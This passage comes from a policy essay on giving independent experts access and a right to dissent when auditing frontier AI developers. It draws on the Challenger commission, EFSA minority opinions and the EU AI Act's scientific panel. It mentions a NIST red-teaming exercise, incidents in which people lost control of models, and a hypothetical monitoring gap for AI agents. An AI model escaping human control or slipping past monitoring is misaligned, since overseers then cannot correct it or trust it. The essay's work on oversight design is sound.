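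A new government brought the group back under an agreement signed in May 2020. The OAS reported that four of the original experts returned because the families had asked for the same people. With the president's support, they gained access to military archives that had been closed to them and found records showing that the armed forces had been watching the students as events unfolded. But they said the army and navy still withheld documents and denied that some existed. The last two experts left in July 2023 for this reason.

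The experts had a broad claim to information, but the civilian government had made the agreement, while the army held much of the evidence. When the army refused to share it, the experts could appeal to the president or the public, but not to anyone independent who could order disclosure. Even a president who supported them could not get them everything. An AI audit body could face a similar problem if the developer signed the agreement but a cloud company held the logs, so the duty to supply information should extend to contractors and affiliated companies.

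The case also suggests that experts can do useful work with partial access. They disproved the official account without questioning any soldiers, because they could compare the prosecutors' claims with the prosecutors' own evidence. Access to one complete file may be more useful than brief access to many.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have four main reasons to refuse information, and they differ in how much they justify.

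A developer may have spent years and billions of dollars on its training methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that an expert who examines several developers could unintentionally pass on what she learned at one to another. This is a good reason to control her notes and restrict her next job, but a weaker reason to keep the methods from her altogether, since she is not a competitor and has promised to keep them confidential.

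Security is a more serious objection. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and a detailed account of how a filter fails is close to instructions for defeating it. Each new person with access is another target for spies. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. However, experts can usually study a model's weights without having a copy of them. Restricting experts to queries would not remove the risk, since Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to work out features of a model's design and to extract its training data. Developers already accept that risk from customers they have never met.

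Customer privacy protects people who have no say in the audit. Users may have told a chatbot about an illness or a divorce without agreeing to let an outside expert read it. Protecting their privacy conflicts with using samples of real use, which were found to be among the most valuable evidence. But experts can often manage with less. The expert in the invented case can show that monitoring failed by using the times and numbers of alarms from each cluster, without reading what users typed.

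Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, may be the hardest limit on access to deal with. After an incident, a developer may ask its lawyers to run the internal inquiry, partly so that people suing it cannot obtain the results. If the developer then shows the report to an outside expert, a court may decide that it has given up the privilege. The law can remove some of this risk. In the United States, for example, a bank can give privileged documents to its supervisor without losing the privilege against everyone else. Privilege also generally covers what people told their lawyers, not the underlying facts, so the expert could still ask for the logs and question the engineers.

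However, outsiders cannot check a developer's claim that a document is confidential. Only the developer knows whether the document contains a valuable method or an embarrassing email, and it has the same reason to call both confidential. The public bears much of the risk if the developer chooses wrongly.

### Ways to narrow the conflict

Much of the disagreement is about copies of sensitive material leaving the developer's control. A developer can let experts read sensitive documents in a room on its premises, on its own computers, with no phones and no downloads. For the model itself, Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets auditors run almost any test indirectly while the weights stay on the developer's servers. More advanced tools can hide the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic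 and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

If everything stays on the developer's computers, the developer can see which files the expert opens and which questions she tests. It might then clean up the next folder before she opens it, or train the model to pass her tests. The audit body could keep the record of her activity itself and show it to the developer only if there were evidence of a leak. Brundage and colleagues likewise want testing environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

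The audit body should vet experts to help decide who sees the most dangerous material. If the developer did the vetting, it would have another way to veto them. Not everyone on a team needs the same access. In company mergers, a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files and keeps them from colleagues who set prices. An AI audit could let two people examine how a safeguard fails while the rest learn only whether it does, although the finding would then depend on those two.

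Interviews carry little risk of theft but considerable risk to the employee. An engineer is unlikely to admit in front of her manager that nobody reads the alarms. Experts should be able to choose whom they interview and speak to them alone, as prison inspectors do with detainees. The developer should not learn who said what. An employee may reasonably want her own lawyer present, but a lawyer for the company would defeat the purpose. The employee would also need protection from dismissal and from any confidentiality agreement that forbids her to talk.

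Developers will still refuse some requests, and a third party has to rule on those refusals. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid escalation and independent mediation, so that disputes do not delay the audit. But a mediator can only encourage agreement. An official audit body could go further and appoint an adjudicator with technical knowledge and a security clearance. The developer would have to name the document and the ground for refusal within, say, three working days. The adjudicator would read the document in private and could order full disclosure, order disclosure with some passages removed, or uphold the refusal. Courts could hear appeals, but the developer would have to preserve the material in the meantime.

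If the developer still refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences, as standards for financial auditors provide. That is fair when the developer has defied a ruling. When it has a good reason for secrecy, the expert should assume neither that the missing file contains something bad nor that the matter is settled in the developer's favour. Her report could state that she was unable to confirm that monitoring worked on one cluster for five weeks, and give the developer's reason for withholding the logs.

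## Dissenting reports

An expert can have good access to a developer's records and still find that the official report leaves out what she learned from them. She can make her disagreement public in several ways.

| Form of dissent | What the reader learns | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Minority opinion inside the official report | Who disagrees, with which part and why, next to the finding itself | The audit body, unless its rules require it to include the opinion |
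| Comment appended to the report | Much the same, if the reader gets as far as the appendix | The audit body, by leaving the comment out or printing an old version |
| Separate publication | As much as the author may lawfully reveal | Anyone who can enforce a confidentiality agreement against her |
| Public objection to a redaction | That something is missing, and perhaps what it concerns | Whoever controls the confidential material, if even the existence of the redaction is secret |
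| Resignation with reasons | That the dispute was serious enough for her to leave | Nobody can stop her leaving, but a confidentiality agreement can cover her reasons |

A minority opinion reaches the most readers because anyone who reads the finding also sees the objection. Many of those readers will not see a separate paper published a month later. Objecting to a redaction discloses the least information, but the expert has to be free to mention that the redaction exists. For evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, that depends on their contracts.

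An expert who resigns attracts attention once and then loses access. The pilot Chuck Yeager left the commission on the Challenger space shuttle accident after about half an hour at one meeting so that he would be free to criticise it, but he gave up the chance to see the evidence.

### Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, led the presidential commission that investigated. The physicist Richard Feynman joined it at the invitation of the acting head of NASA, the agency under investigation, who had once been his student.

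A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed, and NASA's engineers had understood the danger better than its managers. Feynman wanted to know whether the same was true of other parts of the shuttle. He asked three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all put it at about 1 in 200, while the manager, when pressed, said 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman pointed out that by the manager's estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also checked the shuttle's onboard software and found nothing wrong.

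Feynman (1987) recalls that he had trouble getting these findings published. He sent them to Al Keel, the commission's executive officer, who promised to show them to everybody, but he later discovered that the other commissioners had not seen them. Once they had read his report, they liked it but never discussed it, because their meetings dealt only with the wording of existing text. Feynman agreed to publish it as an appendix instead of in the main report. Keel then crossed out whole sections, saying they repeated the main report.

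Rogers wanted to add a tenth recommendation, that the government and the nation should continue to support NASA. The commission had not discussed this at a meeting, but Rogers told Feynman that he had telephoned the other members and they had all agreed. Feynman called three of them. Two had not heard of the recommendation, and the third knew about it and saw nothing wrong with it.

Feynman sent Rogers a telegram asking to have his own signature removed from the report unless the commission dropped the recommendation and published his appendix uncut. As a compromise, the commission published the appendix and turned the recommendation into a concluding thought in which it "urges" support for NASA.

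This account is Feynman's own, and Rogers or Keel might have told it differently. Feynman thought Rogers had run the commission well and admitted to being a problem for him. Even by his account, Feynman had no right to dissent. He had a strong bargaining position because the commission wanted a Nobel Prize winner's signature and he knew he could publish his report alone. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* reported his criticisms in June 1986, before the appendix came out. An unknown engineer who made the same threat might have had her name removed from the cover.

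### Minority opinions in scientific assessments

Scientists who advise the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, do not have to bargain like this. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) requires EFSA's expert panels to decide by majority and provides that "Minority opinions shall be recorded."

EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2019) set out how this would work from January 2020:

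- Any member of a panel can write a minority opinion, but must present it no later than the meeting at which the panel is due to adopt its own.
- The author must put her name to it, identify the part of the majority's opinion that she disputes and give her arguments.
- The panel must discuss it, and the minutes record any comments.
- EFSA must include it in the published opinion.

The majority can answer a minority opinion but cannot delete it, and a dissenter cannot surprise her colleagues with one after the vote. Everything else members say or write during their deliberations is confidential, so they can try out ideas without worrying about being quoted. FoodNavigator's *EFSA up and running* (2003) reports that when EFSA started work, its board was trying to combine openness with confidential discussion and wanted to encourage dissenting views. EFSA's later *Implementing Rule of the Management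 Board of the European Food Safety Authority* still has an article on minority opinions.

The protection has some gaps. Members serve three-year terms, and the board that decides whether to reappoint them can also dismiss them for "not contributing effectively", which is vague enough to worry a persistent critic. EFSA can remove confidential material from any opinion before publishing it. The rules also make an exception for urgent cases that a panel decides in writing, when a dissenter is most likely to feel rushed. The EU's scientific panel on AI also votes, so it needs a rule for outvoted members.

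The International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on the safety of advanced AI, has a weaker rule. Britain commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Its advisory panel includes 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The UK government's procedural notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), states that the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. Contributors should try to reach a consensus, but the report can include dissenting views if they cannot.

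"Can" is weaker than EFSA's "shall" because a contributor cannot insist on including a dissent. This matters less in a scientific survey than in an audit, because a survey does not decide whether a particular company has met its duties, and it mostly uses research that other scientists can read. An overruled contributor can publish her own paper on the same studies, but an outside expert who has seen a developer's confidential logs usually cannot publish what they show, so an audit body needs a firmer rule.

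### Comments on air accident reports

In air accident investigations, the right to disagree belongs to states. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, lets states that take part in another state's investigation comment on the draft report. If comments arrive within 60 days, the investigating state must either change the report to include their substance or, if it disagrees with them, append them when the other state asks, according to France's air accident investigation bureau (BEA, 2023).

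This procedure broke down after an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Ethiopia led the investigation and consulted the BEA and the American NTSB on a draft from January 2021. Both agencies thought the draft included too little about the crew's performance. They were also dissatisfied with a revised draft and asked Ethiopia to append their comments.

Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022 with a link to an outdated version of the American comments, according to the NTSB (2022). The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 quotes the BEA as saying that the link to its document also did not lead to the comments it had asked Ethiopia to append. Both agencies published their full comments themselves. The final report also contained material that the Americans had not been able to review, so the NTSB (2023) issued further comments in January.

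The treaty gave both agencies the right to have their comments appended, but they had no quick way to enforce it. They could still publish their comments because each had its own website and the standing to use it. An individual expert bound by confidentiality would have neither. An AI audit body should therefore print the dissenter's final text word for word and show her the final report before publication, since a late change could make her objection irrelevant or give her a new one.

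A dissenter may be wrong. The NTSB is an American agency, and the 737 MAX is an American aircraft. The more a report discusses the crew, the less of the blame may fall on the manufacturer. The NTSB may still have been correct about the crew, and because its name was on the comments, readers could take its possible interest into account.

### Reservations about leukaemia near La Hague

La Hague, in Normandy, has a plant that reprocesses nuclear waste. In January 1997, a study suggested a link between leukaemia among young people nearby and local habits that could expose them to the plant's discharges. An expert commission studied the question for six months amid constant conflict. In July, two French ministers asked Annie Sugier, of the state's nuclear safety institute, to lead a new group.

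*Déconfiner l'expertise sur les faibles doses de rayonnements ionisants* (Remy and Estades, 2006) describes how Sugier insisted on including independent associations, some of them critical of the nuclear industry. The nuclear site operators objected but gave way when the ministries backed her. *Estimation of the Risk of Radiation-induced Leukaemia among Young People* (Rommens, Laurier and colleagues) lists operators, authorities, French and foreign experts and environmental organisations among the members.

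The group of about 50 asked for the figures behind the operators' results and redid the calculations. It considered 75 radioactive substances in the plant's discharges, 39 of which were missing from the list supplied by COGEMA, which ran the plant. These additions did not greatly increase the total radioactivity. In July 1999 the group estimated that local nuclear sites would have caused 0.0014 cases of leukaemia between 1978 and 1996 among the area's 6,656 residents aged under 25.

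Sugier wrote the first draft of the conclusions, and the whole group went through later versions line by line. Members who disagreed could have an alternative proposal included in the main text or add a reservation after a shared conclusion. Some noted in a reservation that 0.0014 was an average estimate and that the group had not worked out how uncertain it was. They therefore felt they could not conclude that the discharges were unlikely to have contributed to the leukaemia cases.

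This dissent was useful because it gave readers both the estimate and a reason to be careful with it. The members argued that the group could not yet be as sure as its conclusion suggested, without claiming that the plant had caused leukaemia. But the passage refers only to "certain members", where EFSA's rule would have required names, so readers could not tell who had doubts or how many did.

In August 2000 the ministers gave the group a second assignment, which included the missing analysis of uncertainty and a study of the plant's chemical discharges, whose omission one of the associations had criticised. Answering all the ministers' questions took five years. The recorded doubts may have helped prompt this extra work, but we cannot know whether the ministers would have ordered it anyway.

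Newspaper readers and local residents were more likely to see a summary than the report itself. COGEMA (1999) told the press that the percentage of cases attributable to the nuclear industry was too low to establish any link. It also gave 0.0014, a number of cases, as a percentage. A page on the website of Areva, the group that later included COGEMA, calls the conclusions "clear". The dissenters could at least reply in public, because members were free to discuss the work with journalists as long as they did not pre-empt results the group had not yet approved.

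### The withheld NIST report

A right to add a minority opinion to an official report is useless if the report is never published. In October 2024, the American standards institute NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day red-teaming exercise in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers looked for weaknesses in AI systems by trying to make them misbehave.

NIST never published the report, as a participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED story, attributes this to a wish to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. It cites unnamed sources, and NIST and its parent department declined to comment.

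The researchers could tell reporters what had happened, as at least one did anonymously, or write about it themselves, as the blogger did. They could probably repeat some of the tests, since one of the systems was Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. But they could not make NIST publish the report, and they had no official text to attach an objection to. The public heard about it from WIRED in August 2025, ten months after the exercise.

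A deadline would help in such cases. If the official body had not published within, say, 90 days of receiving the finished report, the experts could publish a short account of what they examined and found, leaving out anything an attacker could use. The forest monitor in Cameroon had a similar right when the ministry put off a validation meeting for more than 30 days.

### Dissent and evidence

A right to dissent allows an expert to say that she disagrees and why. A right to publish evidence is broader, because it would also allow her to release logs, test results or internal messages.

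In the invented case, the expert could describe the five-week gap in monitoring and write that the official report was wrong to call it a minor irregularity. An attacker could not learn from this how to get past the monitoring, but might learn it from the logs, which might also contain information about the developer's customers.

However, readers cannot check what she says. She could give the evidence to the adjudicator who rules on access disputes. The adjudicator could then publicly confirm that the records exist and match her description, without having to decide whether "minor irregularity" was a fair term. A court or parliamentary committee could examine the records later if the dispute became serious.

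A right to publish evidence would not replace a right to dissent. If an expert released 10,000 lines of logs but was not allowed to explain why they mattered, most readers would be no better informed.

### The argument for a right to dissent

The argument has five premises:

1. The people who write an official finding sometimes have reasons to soften it that have nothing to do with the evidence, such as wanting to please a minister or keep a developer cooperative.
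2. Readers usually cannot tell that this has happened, because much of the evidence is confidential.
3. An outside expert who has seen the evidence can sometimes tell.
4. If she has no right to speak, the people who softened the finding can often silence her.
5. A reasoned dissent without dangerous details usually does less harm than a softened finding that nobody challenges.

If all five premises are true, a state that wants reliable audits should give outside experts a right to dissent. The reported reasons for withholding the NIST report support the first premise, and the second is hard to deny. The third depends on the other conditions, since an expert who saw only a dashboard would have little to disagree with. Feynman is at most a weak counterexample to the fourth, because few experts have his fame. The fifth is the most disputed.

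One reasonable objection to dissenting reports is that they weaken the body's authority, though a divided decision can still be binding. A developer ordered to repair its monitoring could point to the dissent and say that even the auditors disagree. Public auditors have traditionally valued a single official voice, as the Philippine ban on parallel audits shows. But EFSA's majority opinion remains the official one when members dissent, and judgments in many countries are just as enforceable when judges publish dissents. An AI audit body could state in its rules that a dissent does not delay an order. The body would probably lose more authority if people learned years later that it had hidden a disagreement about a serious failure.

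A second worry is that dissent rewards publicity-seekers. While Feynman was holding out, an intermediary passed on the accusation that he wanted publicity to sell more copies of his book. Feynman was amused, but some experts do gain from being known for standing up to an AI company. EFSA requires a dissent to include reasons and a named author, and requires discussion before the vote. These rules should discourage the weakest dissents, though not all of them.

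An invented example shows how much unjustified dissents might mislead readers. Suppose official reports leave out a serious failure in 100 of every 1,000 audits, and experts with a right to dissent object in 80 of those 100. They also object without good reason in 45 (5%) of the other 900. A dissent then has a 64% chance of being justified. If publicity tempts experts to object without good reason in 270 (30%) of those 900 audits, the chance falls to 23%.

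But the right to dissent also affects what readers can infer when no expert dissents. Every report carries a 10% risk of a serious omission if experts lack this right, but if they have it, a report without a dissent carries a risk of only about 2%, or 3% if experts are eager for publicity. So even if too many bad dissents wasted readers' time and embarrassed some innocent developers, a report without a dissent would still be much more reassuring than it is now. This works only if experts feel safe enough to dissent.

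A dissenting expert could also reveal secrets without intending to, and even the fact that monitoring has a gap could help an attacker while the gap is open. The audit body could appoint an adjudicator to check the dissent for dangerous details only, within perhaps ten days. The developer could propose cuts, but the adjudicator would decide on them, and the published text would mark where they were made. If a gap was still open, the adjudicator could postpone publication until the developer had closed it, up to a fixed limit so that the developer could not keep the dissent secret by leaving the gap open.

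The last objection is that a right to dissent hardens positions. Experts who can write their own opinion may stop trying to persuade their colleagues, and may find it harder to change their minds once they have signed it. The La Hague group is some evidence against this. One association member wanted the calculations to include seaweed, which absorbs radioactive substances and which some local people spread on their land as fertiliser. The specialists thought too few people did this to matter, until a survey commissioned by COGEMA found that 12% still did. On another occasion, association members objected to using data from a nearby town to estimate what country people ate. After the group studied the survey together, one of them admitted he was surprised by how similar the two diets were, and the group agreed to use the data.

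The second story comes from an employee of the electricity company EDF, and one group is weak evidence. Still, these members could have recorded their disagreement but kept arguing until somebody changed position. EFSA encourages the same behaviour by requiring a member to present her objection before the panel adopts its opinion, while the majority can still amend the draft and she can still withdraw it.

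## Experts appointed under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, independent experts can take part in the official oversight of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots) in two ways. They can sit on the scientific panel set up under Article 68, which advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission can also appoint independent experts under Article 92 to evaluate a particular model on its behalf, and these can include panel members.

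### How the Commission chose the panel

The panel has 60 members, the maximum allowed by its governing regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). People applied for themselves, so developers and ministers could not control who was nominated. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from testing models to measuring the computing power used to train them.

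At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, if it has a qualified applicant and the panel still covers the subjects it needs. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, complained in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had pressed the Commission to accept these quotas. He doubted that every small country had an expert in advanced AI who was ready for the job, and wanted the Commission to choose people with direct experience uncovering what models can do and what risks they pose.

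The European Commission's list of members includes at least one person from each of the 27 member states. It also includes Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The quotas evidently left room for well-known specialists from outside the EU, though it is impossible to tell from the list who missed out because of them.

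During their two-year term, members may not work for any company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare jobs, consulting work and research funding from the past five years, current investments, and relevant circumstances of their close family. The Commission publishes these declarations. The rules are more lenient about past employment than current employment, which suits a small field.

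The rules are less clear about indirect ties. A member might have no contract with OpenAI but work for a non-profit evaluator that does. The regulation does not expressly exclude such a member, or one who owns shares in a developer. Either would have to declare the interest, and the Commission would decide whether it compromised their independence.

### Tasks, pay and rules of procedure

Panel members may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone in their tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. But the Commission decides who does which task. After consulting the panel's chair, it can appoint a lead author, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. It also appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. National authorities can ask for the panel's help, but the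 AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate.

The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, and it reimburses travel expenses. Members can also draft a warning about a model on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no pay for this. The lack of pay is unlikely to stop a member who is seriously worried, but it favours the AI Office's priorities over the panel's.

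The panel shares control over its rules of procedure with its secretariat, which is run jointly by the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The panel adopts the rules by a simple majority of its members, but only if the secretariat has proposed them and agrees to them. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the rules. The Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the declarations that members signed but does not mention any rules of procedure.

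Under the regulation, the Commission can dismiss members who break the requirements on independence or confidentiality. The call for applications also allows it to dismiss members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively", a ground as vague as the similar one in EFSA's rules. The Commission decides every two years whether to reappoint each member, so members face the pressure that comes with renewable terms.

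### From a suspicion to an evaluation

The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning to the AI Office about a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This low standard of proof makes sense, because the panel has few ways to obtain proof. The procedure works like this:

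1. A member drafts the alert, which must give a contact at the developer and explain the facts and the reasons for concern. She can include information she has gathered herself.
2. She can look for more evidence. If three members want a hearing with outsiders, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. A rapporteur who wants documents from the developer needs the support of one third of the members, which is 20 people, and then the AI Office's approval.
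3. The panel votes on the alert.
4. If the alert passes, the panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure channel. The panel can correct or withdraw it later.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the information arrives. The AI Office then either takes action or closes the alert.
6. Before acting, it informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.
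7. The Commission can request documents under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92 or demand corrective measures under Article 93. Before it asks for access to the model, it can discuss the developer's tests and safeguards with the company.

An alert to the AI Office needs the support of a simple majority of all the panel's members, not just of those who vote. A panel of 60 therefore needs 31 votes in favour. If 30 members vote for an alert, 15 vote against and 15 do not vote, the alert fails even though two thirds of the voters supported it.

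| Members who vote | Votes needed | Share of voters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 | 52% |
| 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 40 | 31 | 78% |
| 30 | 31 | Impossible |

The rules of procedure could change the effect of a low turnout. The regulation allows them to include a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. The regulation does not settle whether the panel could approve alerts this way, but if it could, members who did not reply would help an alert to pass instead of helping to defeat it.

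The Commission justifies the majority requirement by citing the possible consequences for the developer. This is a fair reason to stop three or four people from starting an official case against a company. But an alert imposes no penalty, and the AI Office can close it. A threshold of 20 votes, the number needed to request documents, would still filter out eccentric alerts, and the result would depend less on how many members happen to respond that week.

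Only a rapporteur can request documents, and a member who starts drafting an alert does not automatically become one. Unless the Commission appoints her, she cannot make the request, even if 20 colleagues support her. A rapporteur must also show that she could not do her task without the information and that she is asking for no more than she needs. The AI Office can refuse if it disagrees or foresees a risk to the data.

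Even if the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and contributors may read the documents. If three people hold these roles, the other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence for it. Some might reasonably abstain, which would have the same effect as voting against.

The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, and it must report regularly to the AI Board on how it handles these requests. The regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert, so thirty-one experts could warn that a model was dangerous and be told only that their alert was closed.

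### What panel members can publish

The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception could cover a lot of information. The regulation's list of documents to publish does not include qualified alerts, so the public may never learn that the panel has issued one.

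Neither implementing regulation gives a minority any way to publish its view. Members who vote for an alert that fails have no official document to which they could attach a dissent, and members who think a successful alert exaggerates the risk have no right to add an objection. The panel could create such a right in its rules of procedure, as EFSA has done for its own panels, but the secretariat would have to agree.

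Members can still speak about what they know from public sources, because the secrecy rules cover only confidential information. This freedom is useful after a widely reported incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, but much less so in the invented case, where the expert knows about the five-week monitoring gap only from the developer's records. A journalist could ask for a rejected draft under the EU's law on access to documents, but the same law lets the Commission withhold commercial secrets.

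Secrecy also protects the panel. A developer facing a fine can see much of the Commission's file but has no right to the panel's internal documents or correspondence, so members can argue frankly without worrying that the company will read what they wrote.

### Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance when documents alone are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The European Commission may appoint independent experts for this work or use its own staff. Even a panel that has issued an alert has no right to take part in the evaluation that follows.

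The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, provides three ways to choose the experts:

- The Commission can publish a call for applications. It can use the replies to build a standing list and later pick experts from it without another competition.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can hire experts through its ordinary procurement procedures.

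When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These criteria suggest the Commission expects to appoint organisations as well as individuals. An old contract does not automatically disqualify anyone, but the expert must be independent of every provider, not only the one under evaluation. METR might therefore struggle to qualify to evaluate an OpenAI model while it has people working inside Anthropic. The rule is reasonable, but it may exclude some of the people with the most relevant experience.

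The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. The regulation gives no reason for this, but repeated appointments could make an expert depend on the Commission.

A developer can object in writing that an expert does not meet the legal criteria, but it cannot veto her. The Commission may dismiss her on this basis only if the developer's evidence proves the objection "manifestly and unequivocally". It can also dismiss her if a change in her circumstances casts serious doubt on her independence, or if she fails to protect confidential information. None of these grounds depends on what she finds, which makes them better than the NTSB's broad power to remove a party for being disruptive.

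The rules on access to models are the strongest part of the regulation. The Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and more if necessary.

The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, and set a deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow for serious testing. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not provide access.

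The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This largely prevents the developer from watching what an expert examines.

However, all these powers belong to the Commission, so an appointed expert who wants to see something new has to persuade an official to request it. The access rules also concern the model and may not cover a separate system that monitors AI agents, though the Commission could probably request that system's logs as documents under Article 91. Neither Article 92 nor the 2026 regulation mentions interviews with staff, so an evaluator might have a complete copy of the settings and still be unable to ask an engineer why somebody changed them.

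The regulation gives appointed experts no right to stay on site or to keep their access for as long as they think necessary. The closest it comes to a continuous presence is a provision under which a developer may have to share information in real time, but the Commission must define how and for how long. The Commission could presumably order a connection lasting years, but it could also end the evaluation after a week.

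The regulation does not specify what experts are paid or whether they can publish anything. They must promise to keep sensitive information confidential and available to the Commission, and they are also bound by professional secrecy under the EU treaties. If the Commission never publishes their report, the rules provide no other way for them to make it public.

A developer has more opportunity than an appointed expert to respond to the Commission's findings. Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The expert whose tests produced the evidence has no equivalent right to tell the Commission that it has misunderstood the tests. The expert does not face a fine, but a right to comment briefly would help the Commission too, because its own expert could point out mistakes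 that the developer's lawyers might otherwise raise.

### The EU rules and the five conditions

| Condition | What the law grants | What it leaves to the Commission | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | A statutory basis that the developer cannot withdraw | Whether to renew panel members and whether to appoint evaluators | A right for panel members to join an evaluation |
| Procedures | An open call for the panel, public declarations of members' interests and defined grounds for removal | Who does each task, and how widely an evaluation ranges | An independent person to settle disputes between experts and the Commission |
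| Continuous presence | No right for either kind of expert | How long access or a live data feed lasts | A right to remain on site or connected |
| Information rights | A right for the panel to request documents through a rapporteur, and strong powers for the Commission over access to models | Whether to pass on the panel's request, and what evaluators may see | A claim that experts can enforce themselves, and a right to interview staff |
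| Dissenting reports | Publication of the panel's opinions, with exceptions | Whether the secretariat agrees to a rule on minority opinions | A right for outvoted members or appointed evaluators to publish |

The law gives outside experts good protection against the developer but little against the Commission. In the hypothetical case, the developer could not cancel the expert's pass by citing a security review. If the Commission pursued the monitoring gap, she could probably get the logs. But if it limited the evaluation to tests of the finished model, she could not widen it. If it reduced her finding to a vague half-sentence, her promise of confidentiality would prevent her from describing what it had left out.

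Some of this dependence is hard to avoid, because the Commission has to defend its decisions in court and answer for any leak. It is still worrying, because the Commission can have reason to go easy on a developer. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. An official who had just read that threat might look for reasons to close an alert about an American model.

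The Commission can act on what experts find. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that a developer has broken the law, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Few of the forest monitors or prison inspectors who depend on official goodwill have been backed by such a powerful institution.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. By then the panel had held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models. Members also discussed models that help to improve themselves and whether humans can still monitor what models do.

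The Commission's first known enforcement step was to send information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that leading developers had received requests, but the Commission did not name them.

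No qualified alert or evaluation under Article 92 appears to have become public by early December. There may still have been some, since the Commission has no clear duty to announce an alert. Four months is also a short time to set up an evaluation. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years." Touzet wanted the Commission to focus on the few companies that make the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

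### Evaluators whom developers engage

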